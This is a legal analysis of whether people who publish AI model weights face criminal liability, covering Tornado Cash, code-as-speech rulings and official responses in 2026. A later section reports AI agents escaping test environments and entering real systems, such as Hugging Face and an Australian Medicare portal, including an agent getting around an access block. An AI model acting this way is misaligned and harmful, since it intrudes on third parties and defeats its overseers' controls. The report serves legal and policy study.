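The court's view of irreversibility is what most threatens people who publish weights, because they too choose to release something they cannot later stop, and under the court's reasoning that choice is no excuse. In Dutch law, consciously accepting a considerable chance of computer intrusion can also satisfy the intent requirement for that crime, so a prosecutor might argue that the laboratory accepted such a chance that agents built on its model would enter other people's networks.

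But Tornado Cash hid the origin of every deposit, as its founders had built it to do, and hiding the origin of stolen coins was the crime. Mina's agent did something that neither she nor the laboratory had designed it to do. Pertsev's case also involved human thieves, who had stolen the ether and deposited it. The court attributed the software's part in their crimes to its makers, and did not have to decide what happens when no person commits a crime at any stage.

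The court also thought that Tornado Cash's strong anonymity and lack of controls made it suited to criminal use. Foundation's *Tornado Cash Developer Convicted* (2024), a hostile commentary, puts lawful use at about 84% by the court's own measure. If so, the developer was convicted even though most use of the tool was lawful. Someone who releases a general-purpose model still has a better defence, because translating a letter and breaking into a network are different tasks, whereas Tornado Cash did the same thing for a donor as for a thief.

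#### The objections and the appeal

Judith de Boer, who now represents Pertsev in his appeal, argued in Hertoghs advocaten's *Tornado Cash* (2024) that a system cannot commit a crime. In her analogy, the driver causes an accident, not the car, and Tornado Cash does nothing until someone makes a deposit. She thinks the court treated the software as the launderer because co-perpetrators normally have to work together and Pertsev had never dealt with the hackers. The finance blog Moneyness (2024) disagrees, arguing that a change in the technology for disguising dirty money should not make a crime legal. In its example, three clerks who swapped banknotes by hand, knowing they were stolen, could not expect an acquittal.

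De Boer's car comparison works best when the car has a driver, so it is less helpful for a rogue agent, where no user has decided to commit the crime. Her objection about timing is more useful to someone who releases a model. She argues that the court did not connect what Pertsev knew at a given moment with anything he could still have done about the transactions in the charge. A laboratory that learns about Mina's agent after publishing the weights would make the same objection.

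The defence also commissioned *Expert Report of Coin Center and DeFi Education Fund* from the two advocacy groups. In it, Tuminelli, Pieper and Van Valkenburgh (2025) warn that the theory against Pertsev could criminalise a video-game developer who keeps paying for hosting after learning that a player used stolen money. The example shows why knowledge and continued work cannot be enough for guilt by themselves, but it leaves out the court's finding that concealment was the whole function of Tornado Cash.

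Pertsev left detention in early 2025 to prepare his appeal. As of mid-2026, the Court of Appeal in 's-Hertogenbosch had not set a hearing date, and the moderator of a panel on the case hoped for one in 2027, according to DeFi Education Fund's *Can Code Commit a Crime?*. The Fifth Circuit's ruling that nobody owns the immutable contracts may not help him much, because the Dutch trial court did not rely on ownership. The trial court's judgment does not bind other Dutch courts or American ones.

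### Should the law fill the gap?

According to *Generative AI and Criminal Law* (Panattoni, 2025), most criminal-law scholars would not criminalise harm done by AI, because they think an AI system has no moral agency. Panattoni thinks criminal law may still be needed when the harm is serious, to divide responsibility among the people involved according to their guilt. That would allow a charge against a manager who hid a test result, but perhaps no charge over Mina's agent.

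Others would attribute the agent's conduct to a person or company. Gervais and Nay, whose work the law firm Jones Walker summarises, argue that the law can do this without making AI systems legal persons. They list developers, deployers, integrators and users as candidates, but this leaves open which of them the conduct would be attributed to, the question that matters most to people who release models.

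The forum essay *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI* proposes judging an AI system's acts and apparent intent as if they belonged to whoever runs it, including for criminal liability. OpenAI would be liable for its agents' attack on the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, and a person who runs a DeepSeek model at home would be liable for what it does. The laboratory that published Mina's model would not be liable under this rule. Mina, however, could be guilty of hacking a company she had never heard of, which is hard to reconcile with the ordinary requirement of a guilty mind.

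After the Hugging Face attack, Tech Policy Press' *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* proposed a new corporate offence. A court could fine the company without sending anyone to prison for an act they did not intend, but a legislature would have to decide whether publishing weights without adequate safeguards counts as failing to prevent the harm. Florida's proposed Stop Rogue AI Act would base criminal liability on practical control, according to the news site Forkast. That test would favour a laboratory that cannot control downloaded copies of its model, but Forkast also reports that developers could be liable if a system's design or safety settings facilitated the crime.

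## Does free-speech law protect the publication of model weights?

If prosecutors charged a laboratory with manslaughter over the man who died waiting for an ambulance, the laboratory would probably argue that publishing a model is speech. The First Amendment to the US Constitution bars the government from abridging freedom of speech, and several courts have held that it can cover computer code. No appeal court appears to have decided whether it covers model weights. Even if it does, the laboratory could lose, because the government may punish some kinds of speech and restrict others if it has a good enough reason.

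### When code counts as speech

The early cases were about encryption. In the 1990s, Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program and a paper describing it. Export rules required a licence, which the State Department refused. He sued, and in 1999 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled two to one in his favour. The majority held that source code, which programmers write and read, was expressive because cryptographers used it to explain and test their ideas. It gave no opinion on object code, the version a computer runs.

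The Ninth Circuit then withdrew its *Bernstein* opinion to rehear the case, which ended before the court could rule again. L33tz's *"This Is Not How The First Amendment Works" Storm Defense Tells SDNY* still cites *Bernstein* as the ruling that makes free software a form of speech, but the withdrawn opinion is not binding precedent.

The Sixth Circuit's decision in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) binds federal trial courts in Ohio, Michigan, Kentucky and Tennessee. Peter Junger, a law professor, wanted to post encryption code on his website to show how computers work. The court held that the First Amendment protects source code, comparing it to a musical score, which most people can't read but musicians use to communicate. It told the trial court to apply intermediate scrutiny, which allows the government to restrict speech if the rule serves an important interest unrelated to suppressing ideas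 and doesn't burden much more speech than necessary.

The law in New York comes from *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001). Eric Corley, who published a hackers' magazine, had posted a program that unlocked the copy protection on DVDs, and a federal statute banned distributing such tools. The Second Circuit accepted that source code and object code can both be speech when one programmer shares them with another. But the statute applied to the program because it could make a computer unlock a disc, and the court held that this capability was not speech. It upheld the order barring Corley from posting the program, even though a person had to run the program before it unlocked anything.

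A New York judge could therefore accept that weights are speech and still uphold a restriction on what they can make a computer do.

### Storm's free-speech defence

Storm argued in his 2024 motion to dismiss that all three statutes were too broad because they criminalised publishing code, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2024). Judge Failla followed *Corley*, saying that the First Amendment does not treat the "functional capability of code" as speech (quoted in CoinDesk's *Tornado Cash Dev Roman Storm’s Criminal Case Will Proceed to Trial*, 2024). She added that the government's interest in combating money laundering and sanctions evasion was unrelated to suppressing expression.

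Coin Center's *The disappointing denial of Tornado dev's motion to dismiss* argues that *Corley* is outdated. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law that restricted the sale of data on doctors' prescriptions to drug marketers. Coin Center reasons that if the First Amendment protects raw sales data, it must also protect privacy software. But the group concedes that the Second Circuit has never expressly overruled *Corley*, so a trial judge could hardly disregard it. In *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026), Judge Cheryl Krause read *Sorrell* more narrowly. On her reading, the Supreme Court objected to Vermont's law because it targeted marketing messages the state disliked, which money laundering law does not do.

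Storm based another free-speech argument on the sanctions statute, in which Congress exempted "informational materials", such as books and films, from the president's sanctions powers. He said his code qualified, but Failla disagreed. According to Coin Center, she relied on Treasury regulations that narrow the exemption to exclude software, although on Count Two she had looked only at the statute. The group complained that each time she chose the text that was worse for Storm. A laboratory could face the same dispute if prosecutors accused it of supplying its model to a sanctioned country.

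Storm renewed the First Amendment defence in his Rule 29 motion, described in L33tz's *Roman Storm Files Motion For Acquittal On All Counts*. Prosecutors had blamed him for not rewriting the code to identify users. His lawyers said this made his guilt depend on the content of the code, so the charges had to survive strict scrutiny, which requires the government to use the least restrictive means of serving a compelling interest. They also warned that convicting him would deter other developers from publishing decentralised software.

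Prosecutors answered that Storm's code performed a function, and the defence replied that all software does. Under *Corley*, the First Amendment protects the information that code conveys to other programmers, but the government can regulate what the code makes a machine do. The defence's reply is a fair objection to a rule that functional code is never speech, but *Corley* did not adopt that rule. Much of the case against Storm also concerned his running of the website and relay system, which would be conduct even if all the software were speech.

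Failla indicated at the April 2026 hearing that she would not discuss the constitutional issues, according to Baydakova's *No Acquittal For Storm Today*. If the conviction stands, Storm can raise them before the Second Circuit. A three-judge panel there would normally have to follow *Corley*, but the full court could overrule it.

### The dispute over weights

In *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, law professor Rozenshtein (2024) argues against protection because he thinks weights are not speech. He argues that anyone with a basic knowledge of Python can read a small model's source code, but even an expert learns nothing from reading its weights. A typical model has billions of these numbers, and people use them mainly to run the model.

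Supporters of open models emphasise what people learn from them. An industry letter published by Microsoft (August 2026) describes open-weight models as ones that anyone can "download, inspect, modify, and run". Researchers examine weights to find out how a model stores a fact or why it refuses a request, and they publish altered versions so that others can check their results. CDT (2024), a civil-liberties group, told the US government that it might have to tailor any restrictions on open models to satisfy the First Amendment. *Corley* supports the researchers' claim to First Amendment protection, because the Second Circuit protected object code exchanged between programmers even though few people can read it.

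Rozenshtein borrows a good answer to the broadest version of this argument from the law professor Orin Kerr. Handing someone a padlock may be the best way to teach them how it works, but that doesn't make the padlock speech, since almost any object conveys information about itself. The answer is weaker when a researcher publishes a small model to prove a claim in her paper, such as that a hundred training examples can undo a model's safeguards. She is using the weights as evidence for an idea, much as Bernstein used his code.

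Another article in Lawfare, the legal publication that also ran Rozenshtein's, argues that laws aimed at language models regulate "pure speech" and should face strict scrutiny. It makes this claim only about language models, not about systems built to play Go or fold proteins. A rogue agent is hard to classify this way, since the same model can write an essay and a command that breaks into someone else's server. Rozenshtein accepts that people may have a right to use models, just as they have a right to buy video games. But he notes that most people use models through a company's servers and never need the weights.

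The best-known ruling on AI output came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* in May 2025. Megan Garcia sued the company after her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to one of its chatbots, killed himself. The company argued that its users had a First Amendment right to receive the chatbot's words. Judge Anne Conway, of the federal trial court in Orlando, let the company raise its users' rights but was not prepared at that stage to hold that the output was speech. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so an appeal court is unlikely to review her ruling. The ruling would be of limited use in a case about weights, because a court could protect a model's output without protecting the weights themselves.

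Whether free-speech law protects the publication of model weights was also unsettled in 2026, when *Securing the Weights* (Trevino and Nikolich, 2026) took up the question. Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, was looking for suitable test cases. thezvi's *The Once And Future Fable #5* quotes him dismissing "code is speech" as "copium", or wishful thinking.

#### Files for printing guns

The most recent appeals court ruling on code involves Defense Distributed, a Texas company that publishes files for making guns on a 3D printer. In 2018 New Jersey made it a crime to send such files to residents who are not licensed gun manufacturers. The company challenged the law, and on 12 February 2026 the Third Circuit unanimously upheld the dismissal of its case.

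Krause wrote that anyone who claims First Amendment protection for code must show that the restricted use of the code communicates ideas, and that courts should consider the code's technical form, how people use it, who is communicating with whom, its purpose, and what it communicates, if anything. Defense Distributed lost because its complaint did not explain what its files were or what they did, and it had declined an earlier chance to add those facts. The court therefore did not decide whether gun files are speech.

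Under this test, two people could publish almost identical weights and one could have a much stronger free-speech claim than the other. A laboratory that releases a model with a paper for other researchers could argue that it is exchanging ideas. Someone who modifies the model and recommends the new version for emptying bank accounts would struggle to make that argument. Krause wrote that laws against distributing ransomware are not automatically unconstitutional.

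She also drew on an older case about a mushroom guide, *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991). Two readers who relied on the guide ate poisonous mushrooms and needed liver transplants. The Ninth Circuit would not treat the book's contents as a defective product, but it said that an aeronautical chart was different because pilots use it as a tool, like a compass. Most people who download a model also use it more as a tool than as something to read.

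Defense Distributed had argued that its files were "mere information stores" that did nothing by themselves. A laboratory could say the same of weights, which do nothing until another program loads them. Krause did not rule on the argument. *Corley* suggests it would be unlikely to succeed in New York, since Corley's program also did nothing until somebody ran it.

Commentators disagree about which side the ruling helps. Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) says it improves technology companies' chances of protection, while *Is Code Protected Speech?* (2026), a law-journal commentary, calls the test a new obstacle. The second reading seems more accurate for people who release weights, because they would have to prove how others use a file they can no longer track.

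In August 2026, Defense Distributed (2026) asked the U.S. Supreme Court to decide whether the First Amendment covers communicative code automatically or only when it shows further signs of expression. New Jersey waived its right to respond, but the Court requested a response, which the state filed on 25 November, according to the docket for *Defense Distributed v. Jennifer Davenport* (2026). The justices had not yet said whether they would hear the case. If they do, their ruling could largely determine how lower courts treat model weights.

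### Speech that the government can punish

A releaser who persuaded a court that weights are speech would next have to deal with the exceptions. Each requires a particular state of mind:

| Rule | What prosecutors must show | State of mind |
|---|---|---|
| Speech integral to a crime | The speech was part of committing another crime | Whatever that crime requires, which for conspiracy or aiding is intent |
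| Incitement | The speech was likely to produce imminent lawbreaking | Intent to produce it |
| 18 U.S.C. § 842(p), information for anyone | The defendant distributed information on making or using explosives or weapons of mass destruction | Intent that someone use it in a federal crime of violence |
| 18 U.S.C. § 842(p), information for a particular person | The defendant gave that person such information | Knowledge that the person intends to use it in such a crime |

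The exception for speech integral to a crime is the most useful to prosecutors. It comes from *Giboney v. Empire Storage & Ice Co.* (1949), in which a union picketed an ice company to make it join an illegal boycott. The Supreme Court held that the First Amendment did not protect the picketing because it was part of the crime. In *United States v. Hansen* (2023), the Court applied similar reasoning to a man who persuaded hundreds of immigrants to pay for a bogus route to citizenship. It read the law against encouraging illegal immigration as covering only people who purposefully solicit or assist specific unlawful acts, and held that the law did not violate the First Amendment on its face.

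The incitement exception to free-speech protection would rarely apply to a release of model weights. Under *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the lawbreaking must be imminent, and a model may be online for months before anyone misuses it.

Section 842(p) carries up to 20 years in prison and covers biological and chemical weapons as well as bombs, but it doesn't apply to hacking or fraud. If a person posts a model that can explain how to make nerve gas, prosecutors must prove that she wanted somebody to use the information for violence. If she emails the file to a man who has told her he plans an attack, her knowledge of his plan is enough. Prosecutors would also have to persuade a court that weights count as "information" about making a weapon even though the instructions appear only after a user asks for them.

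Courts have also applied this reasoning to a book. In 1993 a contract killer murdered three people in Maryland, following many of the instructions in *Hit Man*, a manual from Paladin Press. The victims' relatives sued the publisher for aiding and abetting the murders. In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), the Fourth Circuit held that the First Amendment did not block the suit. But Paladin had conceded, for purposes of its motion, that it intended criminals to use the book. The court said that the First Amendment might protect a publisher that only knew some readers could misuse its work. *Rice* would help prosecutors against the modifier, but not against a laboratory that merely expected misuse.

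If prosecutors can prove the intent that *Rosemond* requires of an accomplice, the First Amendment adds little to the defence, because it doesn't protect speech intended to assist a specific crime. It could help a laboratory charged with manslaughter more, since none of these exceptions covers a publisher who merely disregarded a risk. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the Supreme Court allowed states to punish reckless threats but said that incitement requires intent. The laboratory could argue that the intent requirement should also apply to published research. Prosecutors would cite *Corley* and answer that they were punishing what the model did to the dispatch system, not anything it communicated.

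### Fair notice and the rule of lenity

Two other defences don't require weights to be speech. The constitutional guarantee of due process includes fair notice, meaning that a criminal law must be clear enough for an ordinary person to understand what it forbids. Due process also limits how far judges can broaden a law and apply it to earlier conduct. In *Bouie v. City of Columbia* (1964), two black students sat down in a drugstore's restaurant and refused to leave. South Carolina's trespass law prohibited entering property after a warning to stay out, but the state's highest court upheld their convictions by extending the law to people who stayed after being told to leave. The US Supreme Court reversed the convictions because the students could not have foreseen that reading.

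Under the rule of lenity, judges resolve real ambiguity in a criminal statute in the defendant's favour. In *McBoyle v. United States* (1931), a man had arranged for a stolen aeroplane to cross state lines. The law covered motor vehicles, including any "self-propelled vehicle not designed for running on rails". An aeroplane fits those words, but the Supreme Court held that an ordinary reader would take "vehicle" to mean something that travels on land, and it reversed the conviction.

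Storm tried both defences in 2024, and Failla rejected them. Coin Center says that she should have examined FinCEN's regulations, which it considers ambiguous, as well as Section 1960. But the group admits that the statute alone is clear, if extremely broad, and that its argument might not defeat the (b)(1)(C) charge, on which the jury later convicted Storm. However, according to L33tz, Failla said before the trial that she was "troubled by the idea of him being convicted" for omitting identity checks that the law did not require.

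The Blockchain Association (2025), an industry group, made similar arguments in the Samourai case. It said the Justice Department had contradicted FinCEN without telling the public, which denied the founders fair notice. The founders pleaded guilty, so no court ruled on this.

The first person charged merely for publishing a general-purpose model would have a better fair-notice argument than Storm did. In his case, courts had already convicted people who ran mixers, and Congress had defined money transmitting to include transfers "by any and all means". A laboratory has no comparable notice, from a statute or a conviction, that uploading weights is a crime. State AI safety laws rest on the assumption that developers may publish models, and the Trump administration encouraged open weights in its July 2025 AI plan.

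These defences also avoid the hardest parts of a First Amendment claim. The laboratory would not have to prove that users study its weights, and a judge could not excuse a lack of notice by citing the government's important interest in safe networks. Lenity concerns what a statute means, so a judge may be able to rule on it before trial, whereas Krause's test depends on evidence about how people use the code.

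Arguments about vagueness and fair notice would be much less useful if prosecutors relied on an established theory. Aiding and abetting is an old crime, and a person who knowingly helps a gang hack a hospital can't claim he lacked notice just because the software was new. Courts are also less likely to find a law vague if it requires criminal intent. Fair notice would help a defendant most if prosecutors tried to treat a failure to foresee an agent's behaviour as hacking, or an upload as continuing participation in whatever users later did.

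A legislature could remove much of the protection by writing a specific offence. Defense Distributed also argued that New Jersey's law was vague because it covers files that "may be used" to print a gun, and nobody can know what a skilled programmer might do with a file. Krause rejected the argument because the law covers a narrow class of digital models, and a jury can decide whether a particular file can program a printer to make a gun. A ban on AI models that "may be used" for hacking would be harder to defend, since almost any capable model could qualify.

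The fair-notice defense would also protect fewer people after the first case. If an appeals court accepted a new theory of liability but spared the defendant because she could not have foreseen it, the court's opinion would give notice to everyone who released a model afterwards.

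## What have authorities done so far when AI systems caused harm?

In 2026 several AI agents entered computer systems that nobody had told them to enter, roughly as Mina's agent did. Authorities in the United States and Australia have so far responded mostly with civil suits, consumer-protection inquiries and questions from politicians. Arizona has opened a criminal investigation, but no prosecutor appears to have charged a company or its staff over any of these incidents. Florida and France have also opened criminal investigations, but into what chatbots told users or produced for them.

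### Agents that entered real systems

The best-documented incident happened in July, while OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks in an environment that was supposed to be isolated. Satter, Seetharaman and Cai report in *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* that an agent tried to get out around 9 July. The intrusion at Hugging Face, the site where many laboratories publish their open weights, lasted from 11 to 13 July. OpenAI realised that its agent was responsible only after Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July, and disclosed its role on 21 July. About 700 agents took part, according to a complaint that California later filed.

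On 18 June, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicines got around a block on some information in the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI says the agent saw aggregate statistics and internal file names, and that the company found no sign of access to patients' records. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* (2026) reports that OpenAI discovered the breach on 11 August and told the Australian agency on 10 September, in an email to a public mailbox. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach two weeks later.

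Anthropic and Google have had similar incidents. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Google's Gemini model entered the systems of three companies during a security test in May, according to *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії* on the Ukrainian news site bzh.life. The article mentions no official response.

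### How authorities responded

| Date in 2026 | Authority | Subject | Kind of response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 August | 15 state attorneys general | Hugging Face attack | Demand to preserve records |
| 10 September | Senator Josh Hawley | Hugging Face attack | Legislative inquiry |
| 24 September | Australian government | Medicare portal | Official review and forensic investigation |
| 30 September (confirmed) | Federal Trade Commission | AI companies generally | Consumer-protection inquiry |
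| 16 November | California attorney general | Hugging Face attack and other incidents | Civil lawsuit |
| 18 November | Arizona attorney general | Suspected entry into banks | Criminal investigation |

Arizona's investigation is the closest any authority has come to treating a rogue agent's conduct as a possible crime by its developer. Attorney General Kris Mayes said her office was investigating OpenAI and other companies over the "apparent infiltration of banks by rogue AI agents", according to NDTV's *Arizona Investigates OpenAI, Other AI Firms Over Possible Rogue Agents*. She did not name the other companies or the banks, and said only that her office was looking at whether there were ongoing violations of state law.

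State law could matter because the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act requires a person to have intended the access, while Arizona's computer-tampering statute includes an offence of recklessly disrupting a network's services without authority. If an agent had brought down a bank's payment system, Mayes might be able to charge that offence without proving that anyone at the company intended the agent to enter. The offence would be of little use if the agent had entered the system without disrupting it.

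The FBI knew about the Hugging Face attack before OpenAI realised that its agent was responsible, but the bureau declined to comment when Satter and colleagues asked. No federal criminal case over the attack appears to have become public since.

The 15 attorneys general, all Republicans, took a smaller step by telling OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to preserve the company's records (Mack, 2026, *GOP AGs warn OpenAI's Altman to preserve records*). Those records could be used in a civil or criminal case, but the demand doesn't commit the states to bringing one.

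#### The California lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation in September and served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena at the start of October, according to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. He then sued OpenAI on two claims, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). The first is that OpenAI broke the state's Unfair Competition Law by misleading the public about the safety of its testing and by letting agents enter other people's systems. The second is that its unsafe testing is a public nuisance, meaning something that harms a whole community or a large number of people.

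Bonta wants a judge to order changes at OpenAI, take away any profits from the alleged misconduct and impose a penalty of $2,500 per violation on each defendant. According to the complaint, OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If a court counted 80 violations, each defendant would owe $200,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. A court could count violations differently, but an order to change how the company tests its models would probably cost it far more.

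California also makes it a misdemeanour to maintain a public nuisance, so Bonta could have considered a criminal charge. A civil suit is easier to win because he doesn't have to prove it beyond reasonable doubt. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, OpenAI replied that the state seemed to be singling it out for a problem that all the major AI laboratories have found. No court has ruled on the claims.

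Some of Bonta's evidence would also interest a criminal prosecutor. He alleges that before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, the company ignored or missed signs that they were escaping. Satter and colleagues describe earlier warnings too, including notes in which an agent explained how other agents could escape the company's controls. Like the complaints about Marjorie Knoller's dogs, such warnings could show that a company knew of a particular danger and carried on. That would depend on who at OpenAI had seen them by early July, which is unclear from the public accounts.

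#### The FTC, the Senate and Australia

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is investigating possible unfair or deceptive acts by AI companies, which can lead to civil penalties, according to ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). The FTC enforces consumer-protection law and cannot bring criminal charges itself. The investigation covers Anthropic and OpenAI, which had both reported attacks by their agents, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* (2026).

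According to NDTV Profit's *US FTC Launches Sweeping Probe Into OpenAI, Anthropic, Other AI Labs*, the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, began the inquiry before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident, so it was not originally a response to those attacks. The commission expects to demand information and testimony from executives, so it may still learn a good deal about the incidents.

Senator Hawley, who had earlier proposed the ban on AI trade with China, called the decisions of OpenAI's leaders "reckless" (Kapko, 2026, *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*). He sent Altman 16 questions, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI faces Senate probe over Hugging Face breach* (2026). A senator cannot charge anyone, but he can pass what he learns to the Justice Department.

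Australia set up a taskforce to review how the government handles AI-related incidents. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that it also began a forensic investigation with help from the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cybersecurity and electronic intelligence agency. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, called the impact "relatively minor". Albanese warned of legal consequences, but the measures he announced were meant to find out what had happened.

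Under Australian federal law, accessing restricted data without authorisation is an offence only if the person intends the access and knows it is unauthorised, so a prosecutor there would face much the same difficulty as an American one. The government's conduct has also drawn criticism. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that emails and text messages revealed delays in Canberra.

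### Evidence that only the company had

In the OpenAI, Anthropic and Google incidents, each company was testing or using its own model, so the official responses are a poor guide to what would happen to someone who publishes weights. OpenAI could search its records, find the Medicare breach and report it. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the government's own systems had failed to detect the breach and that Albanese said investigators would examine why.

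Suppose instead that a student in Perth had downloaded an open-weight model, built an agent on it and rented a server to run it. If the agent had entered the same portal, the laboratory that published the weights would have had no records to search. The government might never have learned of the breach, or might have mistaken the agent for a human hacker.

California's case also depends on OpenAI's control over the agents it runs. Bonta says OpenAI failed to secure and monitor its tests, and a judge can order it to do better. An order to monitor agents would be pointless against a laboratory that does not run them. His claim about misleading statements would apply more easily to developers of open-weight models. If a laboratory advertised its weights as safe after its own tests had shown otherwise, a state could sue over the advertisement no matter who was running the copies.

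The absence of charges is also only weak evidence that prosecutors have decided against them. Only about four months passed between the Hugging Face attack and Arizona's announcement. Prosecutors charged Storm a year after the Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash, and four years after he and his co-founders released it. The companies do not seem confident about their legal position either. In the prospectus for its share sale, Anthropic warned investors of "unknown legal risks" from rogue agents, according to an NDTV Profit headline.

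### Florida's investigation of OpenAI

The Florida case does have a human suspect, Phoenix Ikner, who is awaiting trial for the April 2025 shooting that killed two people and wounded six at Florida State University. ChatGPT records tied to him include questions about when the student union was busiest, how the country would react to a shooting there, and how many victims it usually takes to attract media attention, according to WPTV's *Florida AG opens OpenAI investigation after ChatGPT records surface in FSU shooting*.

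Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, opened an investigation of OpenAI in early April 2026. KIOS-FM's *Florida AG launches criminal investigation into ChatGPT over FSU shooting* (2026) reports that it had become a criminal investigation by 21 April. The most obvious legal theory is that OpenAI was an accomplice. Under Florida law, someone who aids, abets or counsels a crime can be convicted as if they had committed it.

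Florida judges normally tell jurors that an accomplice must have consciously intended the crime to take place. Prosecutors could charge a friend who told the gunman when the building would be full, knowing why he asked. A conversation with a chatbot might look like similar counselling, but a chatbot cannot have criminal intent in law, so prosecutors would need to find that intent in the people who ran OpenAI. The company says it identified the suspect's probable account after learning of the shooting, and then gave the information to the police. If that is right, nobody at OpenAI knew of his plan in time to help with it or stop it.

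A charge based on recklessness or gross negligence would not require prosecutors to prove intent. They could argue that OpenAI should have designed ChatGPT to detect where the questions were leading. Each question might have seemed harmless by itself, since a student could ask when the union is busiest to avoid the lunch queue. Together the questions look much worse, and OpenAI's servers had all of them. Someone who publishes weights does not receive the questions users put to their own copies, so a prosecutor could not accuse her of overlooking a pattern in them.

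Uthmeier has since relied on civil law. He sued OpenAI on 1 June, and in late September he asked the court to stop the company's development work, according to News Service of Florida's *Florida's Attorney General wants to stop OpenAI development* (2026). No criminal charges against OpenAI appear to have followed. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that at least eight states were already suing the company over harm from its chatbot when California sued.

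Uthmeier also wants new criminal penalties for companies whose AI products aid or abet crimes, according to News Service of Florida's *Florida's attorney general seeks new penalties for chatbot companies abetting crimes* (2026). The request suggests some doubt about whether current law is enough for his case, though he may only want tougher sentences. If the new penalties depended on what the product did rather than what the company intended, they could apply to a laboratory whose downloaded model answered the same questions on a private laptop. They might not apply if they were tied to practical control, like the penalty in Florida's proposed Stop Rogue AI Act.

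### The Paris investigation of X and Grok

French prosecutors have gone further against an AI company than any American prosecutor. They were already investigating Elon Musk's social media platform X when its built-in chatbot, Grok, generated thousands of sexual images of real people without their consent. They added those images to the case on 2 January 2026. The offence carries up to two years in prison and a €60,000 fine, according to itmania.hu's *Franciaország nyomozást indít az AI által lemeztelenített nők deepfake-jei ügyében*.

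Police searched X's Paris office on 3 February with help from Europol, the EU's police agency. The investigation also covered Grok's posts denying the Holocaust and claims that the platform promoted far-right content, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Police Raid X Offices in Paris, Summon Elon Musk* (2026). Prosecutors summoned Musk for questioning on 20 April, but he did not appear.

In May the prosecutors opened a judicial investigation, which puts judges in charge. They asked the judges to place Musk, the former X chief executive Linda Yaccarino and three companies, including Grok's developer xAI, under formal investigation, according to Reuters' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026). A French judge can take that step only with serious or consistent evidence that the person took part in an offence. The judge can still drop the case afterwards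 instead of sending it to trial.

The French theory is easier to apply than Florida's. Holocaust denial and the publication of sexual deepfakes are themselves crimes in France, so prosecutors don't have to connect the chatbot to a later act of violence. Grok made the images, and they appeared on a platform with the same owner. French law can also hold a company criminally liable for offences that its managers or representatives commit on its behalf.

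Very little of this would apply to a person who publishes an image model and takes no part in what users make with it. xAI has published the weights of older Grok models, but the prosecutors' case concerns the chatbot that runs on X. If someone made the same pictures at home with downloaded weights and posted them, that user would be their publisher, and prosecutors would have to treat whoever released the model as an accomplice. Under French law, an accomplice must have knowingly helped. That may be easier to prove than the intent American law requires, though expecting misuse in general might not be enough.

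American states have brought civil cases over the same chatbot. On 23 November Virginia and Oregon sued the companies behind Grok, alleging that they presented the tool as safe while it produced sexual images of people, including minors, without their consent. Virginia cites an estimate of about three million sexualised images in 11 days, according to Libnanews' *Grok* (2026). As in California, the states' case rests partly on what the companies told the public, so they don't need to prove that anyone wanted the images made.

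### People who sell AI tools for crime

Advertising an AI tool to criminals is evidence of intent, which most of these cases lack. In July 2023 the security firm SlashNext described WormGPT, a chatbot sold on a hackers' forum for writing fraudulent emails and malicious software. The seller had apparently built it on GPT-J, an open-weight model that the research group EleutherAI published in 2021 for anyone to use.

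WormGPT's seller and EleutherAI supplied much the same technology to very different customers. The seller's position resembles that of Taylor Huddleston, who wrote NanoCore. EleutherAI had offered a general text generator to the public and had no part in the later product. If a buyer had used WormGPT to defraud a company, prosecutors could have cited the product's advertising as evidence of the seller's intent, but not of EleutherAI's.

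Some sellers of AI tools also commit ordinary computer crimes. In December 2024 Microsoft sued a group it accused of using stolen customer credentials to sell access to its AI services, along with software for bypassing their safeguards. It later named four alleged members and said it was preparing to refer them to law enforcement in the United States and abroad. Prosecutors could charge such people with hacking and fraud without any new theory about AI. Someone who modifies weights he was free to download has stolen no access, so prosecutors would have to rely on what he intended his customers to do.

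In September 2025 a Shanghai court convicted two developers over the output of their companion chatbot app, Alien Chat, finding them guilty of producing obscene material for profit, according to Chinese news reports. The developers had connected the app to a model trained by someone else and written instructions that made it more willing to produce sexual text. The court sentenced one to four years in prison and the other to 18 months, and both appealed.

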